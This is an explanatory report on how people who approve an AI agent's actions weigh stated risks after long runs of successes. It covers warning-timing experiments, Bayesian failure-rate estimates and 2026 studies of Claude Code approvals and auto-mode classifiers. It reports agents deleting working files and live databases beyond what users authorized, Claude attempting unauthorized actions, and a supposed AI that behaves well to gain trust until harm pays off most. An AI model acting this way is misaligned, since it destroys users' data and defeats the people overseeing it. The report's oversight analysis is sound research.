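The difference in Study 1 was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and something other than the order of the information could explain it. People who read the warning at the start pressed the risky button less, so they saw fewer of its good results. Study 2 ruled out this explanation by showing everyone the results of both buttons, and the difference was larger.

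Studies 1 and 2 also left out the few people who saw the $15 loss, which could have distorted the comparison because people who took more risks were more likely to see it. In Study 3, participants didn't find out about any loss until the end, so Barron and colleagues could include everyone. The late-warned group still took the risk much more often.

By expected value, the late-warned group chose better than the early-warned group. The risky button had an expected value of about 11.5 cents, compared with 10 cents for the safe one. Someone who pressed the risky button 100 times had about a 90% chance of earning $13 instead of $10, and about a 10% chance of losing at least $2 overall. The studies show that the order of the information changed people's choices, but not that it led them into a costly error.

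Barron and colleagues tested which group's choices were closer to what people would want if fully informed. In Study 5, 50 other participants read complete descriptions of both buttons. Of those who chose one button for all 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one. Those who could divide the plays between the buttons gave the risky one 24% on average. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning moves people closer to their own preferences.

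That conclusion depends on treating choices from description as the standard, but people may overweight a rare loss they have only read about. Barron and colleagues tried to allow for this by having participants choose for 100 plays at once, because earlier research had found that this brings people's choices closer to expected value.

Study 5 also shows that an early warning did not cancel the effect of experience. Participants in Studies 1 to 3 who were warned from the start still took the risk in 44% to 53% of later choices, far more often than people who only read about the options. Barron and colleagues suggest that experiencing a gain influences people more than reading about it. If so, each successful plan may make an approver more willing to take the risk, even if their estimate of that risk stays the same.

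### Why the late warning had less effect

The late-warned participants had received the information in a different order from the others, and they had also spent 50 rounds getting used to the risky button. In Study 1, they pressed it in 84% of those rounds.

The second difference matters because people tended to repeat their previous choices, which Barron and colleagues call inertia. Their statistical model estimates how likely a person was to take the risk after different runs of choices, allowing for that person's general willingness to take it. The estimates imply a probability of about 87% after five risky choices in a row and about 20% after five safe ones.

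The model divides the effect of timing into two parts. The first is the influence of people's choices before trial 51, which lasts only through inertia. The second is primacy, which here means that a warning has more influence when it comes before the experience.

In the model, the groups differ by about 35 percentage points immediately after the late warning, and earlier choices account for nearly 80% of that difference. The influence of those choices then fades quickly. Over all 50 remaining rounds, the groups differ by about 23 points on average, and primacy accounts for 71% to 90% of that difference, depending on how the model represents past choices.

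But those percentages include some inertia. The direct effect of primacy is only about 7 points. It grows because people who are slightly more inclined to take the risk take it a little more often, and then tend to repeat that choice. Most of the 23 points therefore depend on inertia.

Barron and colleagues also considered whether people who were used to earning 13 cents had come to see 10 cents as a loss, which could have made them more willing to gamble. Under standard versions of prospect theory, this could explain a difference of at most about 10%, but the observed difference was six to nine times larger.

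Study 4 tested whether the timing of the warning still matters when people only watch the outcomes at first. For the first 50 rounds, 60 participants pressed a third button that showed what the other two would have paid, with no money at stake. They then made 50 real choices. The early-warned and late-warned groups did not differ significantly. The early-warned group took the risk in 77% of choices, a much higher rate than the early-warned groups in the other studies.

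Barron and colleagues conclude that a warning has to come when people are making decisions. By that reasoning, a new approver who reads about a risk in training and then watches 50 successful demonstrations may be no more careful than one who reads about it after the demonstrations. However, each group in the study had only about 30 people, so the lack of a significant difference between the groups does not show that order had no effect.

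### A drug warning and its repeat users

Barron and colleagues also give the example of cisapride, a drug for digestive problems that went on sale in the United States in 1993 and had about 5 million users by 1995. That year, the Food and Drug Administration ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind, after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths. A later study of prescriptions found that use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users.

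This matches the laboratory results, but nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random. Repeat users had found that the drug worked for them and, in most cases, that they tolerated it, so they and their doctors may have had good reasons to continue. Barron and colleagues describe their real-world examples as suggestive because people with more experience of a risk may also differ in their beliefs or their willingness to take it.

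Like the repeat user, a repeat approver has a record of good results and may have good reasons to rely on it. Unlike Barron and colleagues' late-warned participants, who did not know they could lose money until the warning appeared, most people who use an AI agent know from the start that it can make mistakes.

### Do people ignore the description or discount it?

Some researchers have argued that people stop using a description altogether once they have feedback. In *Feedback Produces Divergence from Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) found that feedback changed how people chose between options that were also described to them. In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) compared people who had only a description, only feedback, or both.

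Both studies used two problems. One offered 3 points for sure or an 80% chance of 4, and the other offered 3 points for sure or a 5% chance of 64. In Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiment, people with both a description and feedback chose almost exactly as people with only feedback did. Making the descriptions harder to understand made no difference. Two learning models that used only the observed results could account for the choices. Lejarraga and Gonzalez concluded that people neglect descriptions when they have feedback.

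Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2017), in *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, tested whether people ignored the descriptions because percentages are hard to use. Some of the 104 students in Portugal who took part read descriptions that also explained how often each outcome would occur in 10 or 20 tries and how many points to expect in total. In the problem with the 80% chance, people with feedback chose much like those who had no description, even when they had the fuller version. The problem with the 5% chance was inconclusive on this question, because people who had only the fuller description already chose much like people who had only feedback.

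Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, pointed out a weakness in the argument that people neglect descriptions. In Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiment, the description and the feedback gave the same information, so someone who used both would choose much like someone who used only the feedback. The results therefore could not show whether people had ignored the description.

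To separate the two possibilities, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave some people false descriptions. In their first experiment, 172 people recruited online chose between a button that paid 2 points for sure and a risky button that offered a chance of 5 points. The groups with feedback made 100 choices and saw the results of both buttons. The risky button paid out either 80% or 20% of the time, and its label was blank, accurate or the opposite of the truth. The table shows how often these groups chose the risky button.

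| How often the risky button paid | Blank label | Accurate label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 85% | 94% | 70% (label: 20%) |
| 20% of the time | 21% | 24% | 40% (label: 80%) |

The accurate labels made little difference, as in Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiment, but the false ones changed people's choices. If people had ignored the labels, the figures in each row would have been about the same.

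The table also gives a rough idea of how much weight people gave the labels. People with blank labels chose the risky button 64 percentage points more often when it usually paid than when it usually didn't. The false labels shifted people's choices by 15 and 19 points, about a quarter to a third as much. In the last 20 choices, the shifts were still 10 and 15 points.

Weiss-Cohen and colleagues used new payoffs to test whether false labels had just made people choose more randomly, since both labels had moved choices closer to 50%. In one case, the risky button paid 6 points 40% of the time. People with a blank label chose it in 48% of rounds. People who read that it paid 80% of the time chose it in 72%, a shift away from 50% that random choosing would not have produced.

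The labels stopped mattering when one option was much better. When the risky button paid 6 points 80% of the time, people chose it in about 97% of their last 20 choices, whether the label was blank or false. Erev and colleagues found something similar when the gamble was a clearly bad bet, but here only the feedback, not the label, favored the better option.

In a third experiment, people gave a description less weight when it was hard to reconcile with what they had seen. A label giving a 1% chance of winning is not believable when the button pays half the time. An approver who has seen 100 successes in a row can still believe a stated 0.5% chance of failure, because such a run is quite likely at that rate. If the stated chance were 10%, the warning would be hard to believe, since the probability of that run would be less than 1 in 30,000. Exaggerating the risk to get an approver's attention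 could therefore make the warning less effective.

These experiments show that people discount descriptions without ignoring them, but the experiments do not directly test how people treat a rare failure. In the first two, no outcome had a true or stated probability below 20%. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues also told participants that actual frequencies might differ from the labels and that it was up to them to judge each button by its results. These instructions probably encouraged people to discount the labels.

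They also explain that their results fit with those of Barron and colleagues because the $15 loss rarely or never occurred, so the warning contained information that the feedback did not. A warning likewise adds information for an approver who has seen only successes.

### When descriptions help most

Task difficulty also seems to matter. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, argue that earlier studies made descriptions look less useful than they are. Those studies used two buttons with one or two possible outcomes each, so people could quickly learn what they needed from feedback.

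Weiss-Cohen and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks with a complicated mix of gains and losses. They later varied the number of options and outcomes. Descriptions had little influence in simple tasks and more in moderately complex ones, where they helped people find the options they preferred. In very complex tasks, descriptions had less influence again because they became too complicated.

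Lejarraga and Gonzalez found that complexity made no difference. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues got a different result because they changed the task, whereas Lejarraga and Gonzalez changed only how the descriptions were written.

It isn't obvious which kind of task approving AI plans resembles. The plans may be complicated, but an approver who notices only whether each one worked has a very simple record to learn from. On this account, the approver would think an overall failure rate adds little to that record. A short description of which plans are dangerous might have more influence, because learning that from results would take a long time.

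### Does more experience weaken a later warning?

Apart from Barron and colleagues' studies, the best evidence that timing matters comes from *Better early than never*, which reports three experiments with 1,037 participants in total. People learned about their options from a description, from experience or from both. Those who had both sources used both, but the description had more influence when it came first. When people had read the description first, seeing a rare event while sampling did not affect their choices.

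This is hard to reconcile with Barron and colleagues' Study 4, in which order made no significant difference when people only watched the results. That study had only 60 participants and may have missed a real effect. Its rare event was also much too unlikely for most people to see, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

In *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017) found that the amount of experience people had before a warning made no difference to how they responded to it. The researchers had expected people with more experience to have stronger habits and respond less. A label that appeared briefly also had the same effect as one that stayed on the screen.

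The findings may be compatible, because some experience might weaken a warning even if more experience doesn't weaken it further. Barron and colleagues compared people who had no experience before the warning with people who had made 50 choices. An approver might respond to a new risk statement about the same way after 50 successful plans as after 500, but differently from someone who reads it before approving anything. No experiment described here tests that pattern directly with a rare loss.

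### Warnings that backfire

In Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' 2017 study, warnings against a risk could make people take it more often. This is surprising because people usually assume that a warning is harmless even if it fails.

*Warning* (Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues, 2026) explains when a warning can backfire even if it gives people new and useful information. A warning draws attention to the behavior it is meant to prevent. That behavior is often rewarding, as when a driver reads a text message and nothing bad happens, and people with experience tend to underweight rare losses.

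A simple model based on these three points predicts that a warning will backfire at first when people would probably not have thought of the behavior without it. It also predicts that, with experience, people will then choose the behavior more often if it seldom leads to a loss, because someone who tries it out of curiosity will probably get a good result, and then another. Erev and colleagues tested these predictions with warnings about risky clicks, and the results supported them. Two further experiments extended the findings to warnings about danger zones and misinformation.

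A delay can also reverse the effect of a warning. *Warnings Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four studies of advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners. People who saw a warning about side effects bought less than people who saw no warning if they ordered immediately and expected to get the product soon. They bought more if they ordered two weeks after seeing the advertisement, or if delivery was three months away. Participants did not make repeated choices with feedback, so the finding is less relevant to approvers who see the results of each plan.

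Erev and colleagues' first prediction probably does not apply to an ordinary permission prompt, because the approver is already deciding whether to allow the action and does not get the idea from the warning. It could apply to a warning about a setting that lets an agent act without asking. Some users would learn about the setting from the warning, try it, and find that it saves time and almost never causes trouble.

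A precise warning could also reassure people, because they sometimes overestimate the chance of a rare loss, as they did in Barron and Yechiam's experiment. If an approver vaguely fears that one plan in 20 will go wrong and then reads that the figure is one in 200, it would be sensible to check less, unless a failure is serious enough that even one in 200 justifies a check.

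## When is it reasonable to discount a stated risk after many successes?

Every plan that succeeds is some evidence that failures are rare, so an approver who takes a stated risk less seriously after many successes may be reasoning correctly. How far the approver should lower the estimate depends on how much evidence supports the stated figure. A run of 200 successes might justify skipping checks if the figure was a rough guess, but not if it came from thousands of tests. The successes also count for much less if the next plan differs from the earlier ones.

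### Updating a failure rate

Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine an existing estimate with new evidence. For a failure rate, a reviewer can treat the stated risk as if it summarized a record of earlier plans, add the new plans to that record, and divide total failures by total plans.

Suppose the stated 0.5% risk rests on evidence equivalent to 1 failure in 200 trials. After 100 successes, the combined record is 1 failure in 300. After 200, it is 1 in 400, or 0.25%. In the earlier example, a check costs 1 unit and a failure costs 400, so checking now costs as much as it saves on average. If the successes continue, the approver is better off not checking.

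Now suppose the same 0.5% comes from 10 failures in 2,000 trials. Then 200 successes lower the estimate only to 10 in 2,200, or about 0.45%. The approver would need 2,000 successes to reach the break-even point.

In symbols, a beta distribution describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that a Beta(a, b) distribution is equivalent to having seen a events in a + b trials. After r failures in n new trials, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and the new estimate is its mean:

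(a + r) / (a + b + n)

If a check costs c and a failure costs L, checking breaks even when this estimate equals c/L. With no new failures, that happens after the following number of successes:

n = aL/c − (a + b)

The table applies these formulas to the example. The first row represents a rough guess as 0.1 failures in 20 trials. Nobody could observe a fraction of a failure, but the formula works with fractional counts.

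| Evidence behind the stated 0.5% | Estimate after 100 successes | Estimate after 200 successes | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 failures in 20 trials | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2,200 | 20 |
| 1 failure in 200 trials | 1 in 300 | 1 in 400 | 200 |
| 10 failures in 2,000 trials | 1 in 210 | 1 in 220 | 2,000 |

The size of the loss matters too. If a failure lost 4,000 units instead of 400, an approver starting from 1 failure in 200 trials would need 3,800 successes instead of 200 to break even.

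An approver doesn't have to skip checks to collect this evidence. A check that finds nothing wrong also counts as a success.

### The rule of three

A stricter approach is to ask how many successes would contradict the stated risk without any help from earlier evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n straight successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier calculations about small samples. Statisticians often reject a rate if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 5% gives:

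n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An approver needs 598 straight successes to reject a stated failure risk of 0.5% at the 95% confidence level.

The same formula gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. After 100 successful plans, the upper limit is 3%, six times the stated risk.

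An approver may have good reason to stop checking long before 598 successes. If the stated risk is based on 1 failure in 200 trials, the best estimate falls to the break-even point after only 200 successes, although a true rate of 0.5% would still produce a run that long 37% of the time. But if the stated risk has stronger support, such as 10 failures in 2,000 trials, the estimate is still about 1 in 260 after 598 successes, so the approver should keep checking.

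*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that confidence in this statistical sense means something very different from the Bayesian probability of a claim. In the case with strong support, 598 successes reject the 0.5% failure rate at the 95% level, but the Bayesian probability that the true rate is below 0.5% is only about 83%.

Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also backfire by making a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, it was about 5%.

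An approver could make the same mistake with an automated checker that has never raised an alarm. If they assume that false alarms are as common as the record allows, they will take the first alarm less seriously than they should.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of succession estimates the chance of another success when a person has only a record of outcomes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial will succeed is:

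(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He calculated that if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, the odds that it would rise the next day were 1,826,214 to 1.

The rule is Bayesian updating from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. Winkler and colleagues point out that this prior is unrealistic for rare events, because it gives a 50% chance that the event happens more than half the time. The rule therefore tends to overstate a rare risk at first. After 100 successful plans, it gives a failure rate of 1 in 102, about twice the stated risk in the example.

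The rule can also be too reassuring, because it covers only the next trial. Hertwig and Wulff apply it to someone who has lived near Mount Vesuvius for 20 years without an eruption. Under the rule, this person can be nearly certain that tomorrow will be safe too. But people who live near a volcano usually stay for years, and the risk adds up over that time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system, and then observes a period without failures, should see only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. The rule of succession gives almost the same result for plans. After 100 successes, the next plan has a 99% chance of succeeding, but the chance that the next 100 all succeed is only just over 50%.

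A record of successes is therefore nearly useless for ruling out the most serious harms. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Someone with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failing for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running another billion without failing.

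Catastrophic failures also affect which records exist. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that operators of such robots effectively collect only data without catastrophic failures. If the first catastrophe destroys the robot, every robot still working has no catastrophes on its record, however common catastrophes are.

Laplace knew that his rule left out important information. He added that the odds of a sunrise are far greater for someone who understands why the sun rises. Knowing how something works can also be a reason for more caution. An AI agent with the password to a company's live database may be able to delete the database, even if it has never deleted anything before.

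### When past successes are weak evidence

These calculations assume that every plan has the same chance of failing, that one plan's result doesn't affect another's, and that the approver can tell which plans failed. In real approvals, these assumptions are often false.

**The new plan may differ in kind from the earlier ones.** InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) describes a developer who gave the coding agent Claude Code 11 recovery tasks. The first ten went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of some files. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes. If the earlier tasks involved no such folders, their success was no evidence that the agent could handle a task that did. Even if all the tasks had been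 alike, ten successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Developers face the same problem when they test AI models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad response, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

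But this works only if the test includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts could be much too low if a rare kind of prompt was missing. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all 11 language models they tested. An approver who knows only whether each plan succeeded has even less information than these forecasters did.

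**The stated risk may apply to this plan instead of the average plan.** Suppose 99 plans in 100 are routine and never fail, while the other changes live data and fails half the time. The average failure rate is 0.5%. An approver who has seen 100 routine plans succeed has learned nothing about the dangerous kind, so they have no reason to discount a warning that the next plan has a 50% chance of failing. Checking that plan saves 200 units on average, while checking a routine one saves nothing.

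**Failures may be hidden or delayed.** If approvers discover only half of the failures, 200 apparent successes provide about as much evidence as 100 confirmed ones. If a corrupted file usually goes unnoticed for a month, the plans approved this month provide almost no evidence about that kind of failure.

**The AI system may have changed.** *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much of an old record to keep when conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. The paper finds that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones, though the exact figure depends on its cautious assumptions. The car itself stayed the same, but the paper's argument against keeping or discarding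 the whole record could also apply when a company replaces an agent's model.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes evidence that agents that modify themselves as they work can become less safe. The share of unsafe tasks that one agent, SEAgent, completed on a benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey also cites evidence that experience with only harmless tasks can make agents more vulnerable to attacks on later high-risk tasks. For such an agent, risk could increase after a long run of successes.

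**The agent's permissions may differ from those it had during earlier successes.** OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent deleted a rental software company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the error began in a test environment, but access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live data. Successful work in a test environment is weak evidence about what happens when an agent can access systems outside it.

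**Someone may be choosing when the failure happens.** A fraudster may repay several small loans before disappearing with a large one. An attacker who controls part of an AI system, or a system with harmful goals of its own, might behave well until a failure would do the most damage. The approver would see the same earlier successes from a system that was trying to gain their trust.

A perfect record can even make it slightly more likely that a system is waiting to cause harm. Suppose an approver thinks there is a 1% chance of this and a 99% chance that the system is an ordinary one that fails 0.5% of the time. A waiting system would certainly succeed 100 times in a row, while an ordinary one would have only a 61% chance of doing so. After 100 successes, the probability that the system is waiting has risen from 1% to about 1.6%.

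Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found a similar effect without an attacker. When results from different runs may be correlated, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with some failures.

### When the stated risk is weak evidence

Sometimes the warning deserves less trust than the approver's experience. Some tools show the same warning with every plan, so it can't help an approver tell a dangerous plan from a safe one. Other warnings overstate the risk. If a warning gives a 10% chance of failure for every plan, 29 straight successes are enough to reject that figure at the 95% confidence level.

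An approver can also mistake an upper limit for an average. Suppose a developer tests 600 plans, sees no failures, and uses the rule of three to report a risk of "up to 0.5%". Even the rule of succession, which tends to overstate rare risks, gives an estimate of only 1 in 602. In the example, an approver who knew where the figure came from could reasonably skip the check from the start, if the tested plans were similar to the new ones.

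The figure may also describe an older model. If a newer one fails less often, an approver who notices this and checks less is responding correctly. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that even when people are certain new software is better, reusing all their beliefs about the old software can make the new software look too reliable after a run of successful tests.

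This can happen because an improvement may make a fault harder to notice. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the old model had a fault that ruined 10% of its plans, and otherwise it never failed. A run of 100 successes would almost rule out the fault. Now suppose the new model is equally likely to have the fault, but the fault would ruin only 1% of its plans. The new model is certainly no worse than the old one, but 100 successes would still leave a 27% chance that it has the fault. Its estimated failure rate would be 0.27%, just high enough to make checking worthwhile in the example.

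### How to tell justified updating from underweighting

An approver who stops checking after many successes may have updated correctly or may be underweighting the rare failure. Comparing the decision with the updated risk estimate can show which. For example, say checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 400, and the stated 0.5% risk is based on 1 failure in 200 trials. After 100 comparable successes, the estimate is 1 in 300, so skipping the check is a mistake. After 300, the estimate is 1 in 500, so skipping it is reasonable.

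People may disagree about how much evidence a stated risk represents, so asking approvers for their own estimates also helps. Someone who puts the failure rate at 1 in 250 and still skips the check is underweighting the failure by their own standard. Most of the students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment underweighted failures in this way.

An experiment could test this more directly by giving everyone the same experience but different evidence for the warning. Suppose all participants watch 300 plans succeed and read that the risk of failure is 0.5%. Half learn that this figure comes from 1 failure in 200 trials, and half from 10 failures in 2,000. Adding the 300 successes lowers the estimates to 1 in 500 and 1 in 230, so people who update correctly would skip the check in the first group and keep checking in the second. People who underweight the failure enough would skip it in both.

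The experiment could also vary whether people read the warning before or after the 300 successes. People who update correctly would reach the same estimate in either order, so correct updating could not explain a difference like the one Barron and colleagues found with a $15 loss.

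## Do people who approve AI actions grow less careful with experience?

People who approve an AI agent's actions seem to get worse at catching dangerous ones as a session goes on. The effect of months of use is less clear. Experienced users let agents do more without asking, but they also interrupt them more often, and some of the change may be a reasonable response to better agents.

No published experiment appears to have both told people how likely an AI system's plans are to fail and varied how many successful plans they had seen. The 2026 studies therefore show what approvers do after many uneventful approvals, but not how much a stated risk still affects their decisions.

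### Catching a dangerous command late in a session

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the largest study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

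The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action can go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and this rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. This suggests that commands late in a session were no harder to recognize than early ones, at least for an AI system.

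The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so these testers would have added almost nothing.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with a run of harmless prompts making people less careful. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Even if it did, only testers who got through 50 prompts could be in the late group. People who approve quickly may reach that point more often than people who read every prompt. The late group would then block fewer commands even if nobody's behavior had changed.

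Testers also approved most of the dangerous commands from the start. They approved about 83% of those that appeared early and about 95% of those that appeared late, so whatever caused the increase explains only a small part of what they missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default, which gave it a commercial reason to show that manual review works poorly.

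Anthropic does not say whether it told the testers how likely a dangerous command was. A tester who approved one may have read it and decided the risk was too small to matter, or may not have noticed the danger. Only the first case would be like discounting a stated risk. Tiredness and habit could also have contributed to the decline.

### How good the classifier is

A high blocking rate is less impressive if a classifier also blocks a lot of harmless work. The version described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use of Claude Code. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a statement or approval from the user as permission for the action.

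The August account includes some evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic looked for actions that users had not explicitly asked for and that did harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database. An AI model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

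In both accounts, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. This advice depends on reviewers being more careful than most of Anthropic's testers were.

### Programmers who saw their mistakes

A smaller study found that people can become more careful during a session if they learn about their mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. In one of these, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them.

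The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues give no matching figure for visible defects, but report that the programmers readily identified them. The programmers also had to get the checks to pass before moving on.

The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but did not give a probability of failure. Participants were still often confident in code that was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect and gave a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

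In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, but only 35 cases included a relevant test whose result could have revealed the defect. In the refund task, for example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, but rerunning the supplied example might not have.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but recognized the defect more often when they did. Practice with the tasks may have helped too. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved dangerous commands that had no consequences.

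The effect of seeing a failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is the opposite of the wavy recency effect. But only six people contributed to the 1 of 11 figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Four of every six tasks in this experiment also had defects, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to rare failures.

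### Approval rates for actions and plans

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people have become less careful. If 1 prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.5% of all prompts. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, but the agent may have improved, or the mix of users and tasks may have changed. Many people have also set rules that let some actions run without a prompt, so those actions no longer count toward the rate.

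Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Whatever makes people approve individual actions so readily doesn't seem to carry over fully to plans, even in the same product. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would catch a dangerous plan.

Users have little reason to object to most permission prompts, but when they review a plan, they also have to judge whether it is the right way to do the work. They may reject a safe plan because the agent misunderstood the task or left something out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept adding unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when the project already had one.

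Frequent rejections may still give people a reason to keep reading plans. Suppose an approver recalls ten past cases at random, as the small-samples hypothesis suggests. At these rates, the chance that the approver rejected at least one of them is about 26% for permission prompts and more than 99% for plans. Someone who relies on such memories would find that reading plans is often worthwhile and reading permission prompts seldom is.

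However, they would mostly remember plans that were unsuitable, not dangerous. A person could become very good at spotting an unnecessary email service and still overlook the step that deletes a backup. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were risky, or whether the rejection rate changes as users gain experience.

A person reading a plan also cannot catch a failure that is not in it. Mittal and colleagues identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about AI agents, and 11.5% involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. People chose to post these complaints, so the figure does not show how often agents do this.

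### Experience over months

The best evidence on longer experience is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so the agent did not need permission for any action. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

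Experienced users may have become less vigilant. They no longer see each action before it happens, and an interruption may come too late. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database and backups took only nine seconds. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and neither reason is specifically about danger.

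Anthropic favors another explanation, that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users decide on each action before it runs, so they can reject it at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may be sensible for software work, where people can usually test the code and undo mistakes. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

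Both readings may be right, for different kinds of failure. Watching the AI and interrupting it could work well for the many mistakes that people can undo, but badly for the few they can't. The rare failures that matter most to a repeat approver are likely to be ones that people can't undo.

The increase in interruptions can also be seen as large or small. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, nearly double the 5% for new users, but the news site The Decoder described them as not intervening much more often.

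Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Claude Code originally required approval for each action, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

The most experienced users were also unusual. The auto-approval data covered users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad failure early may have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions, as the hot-stove effect would predict.

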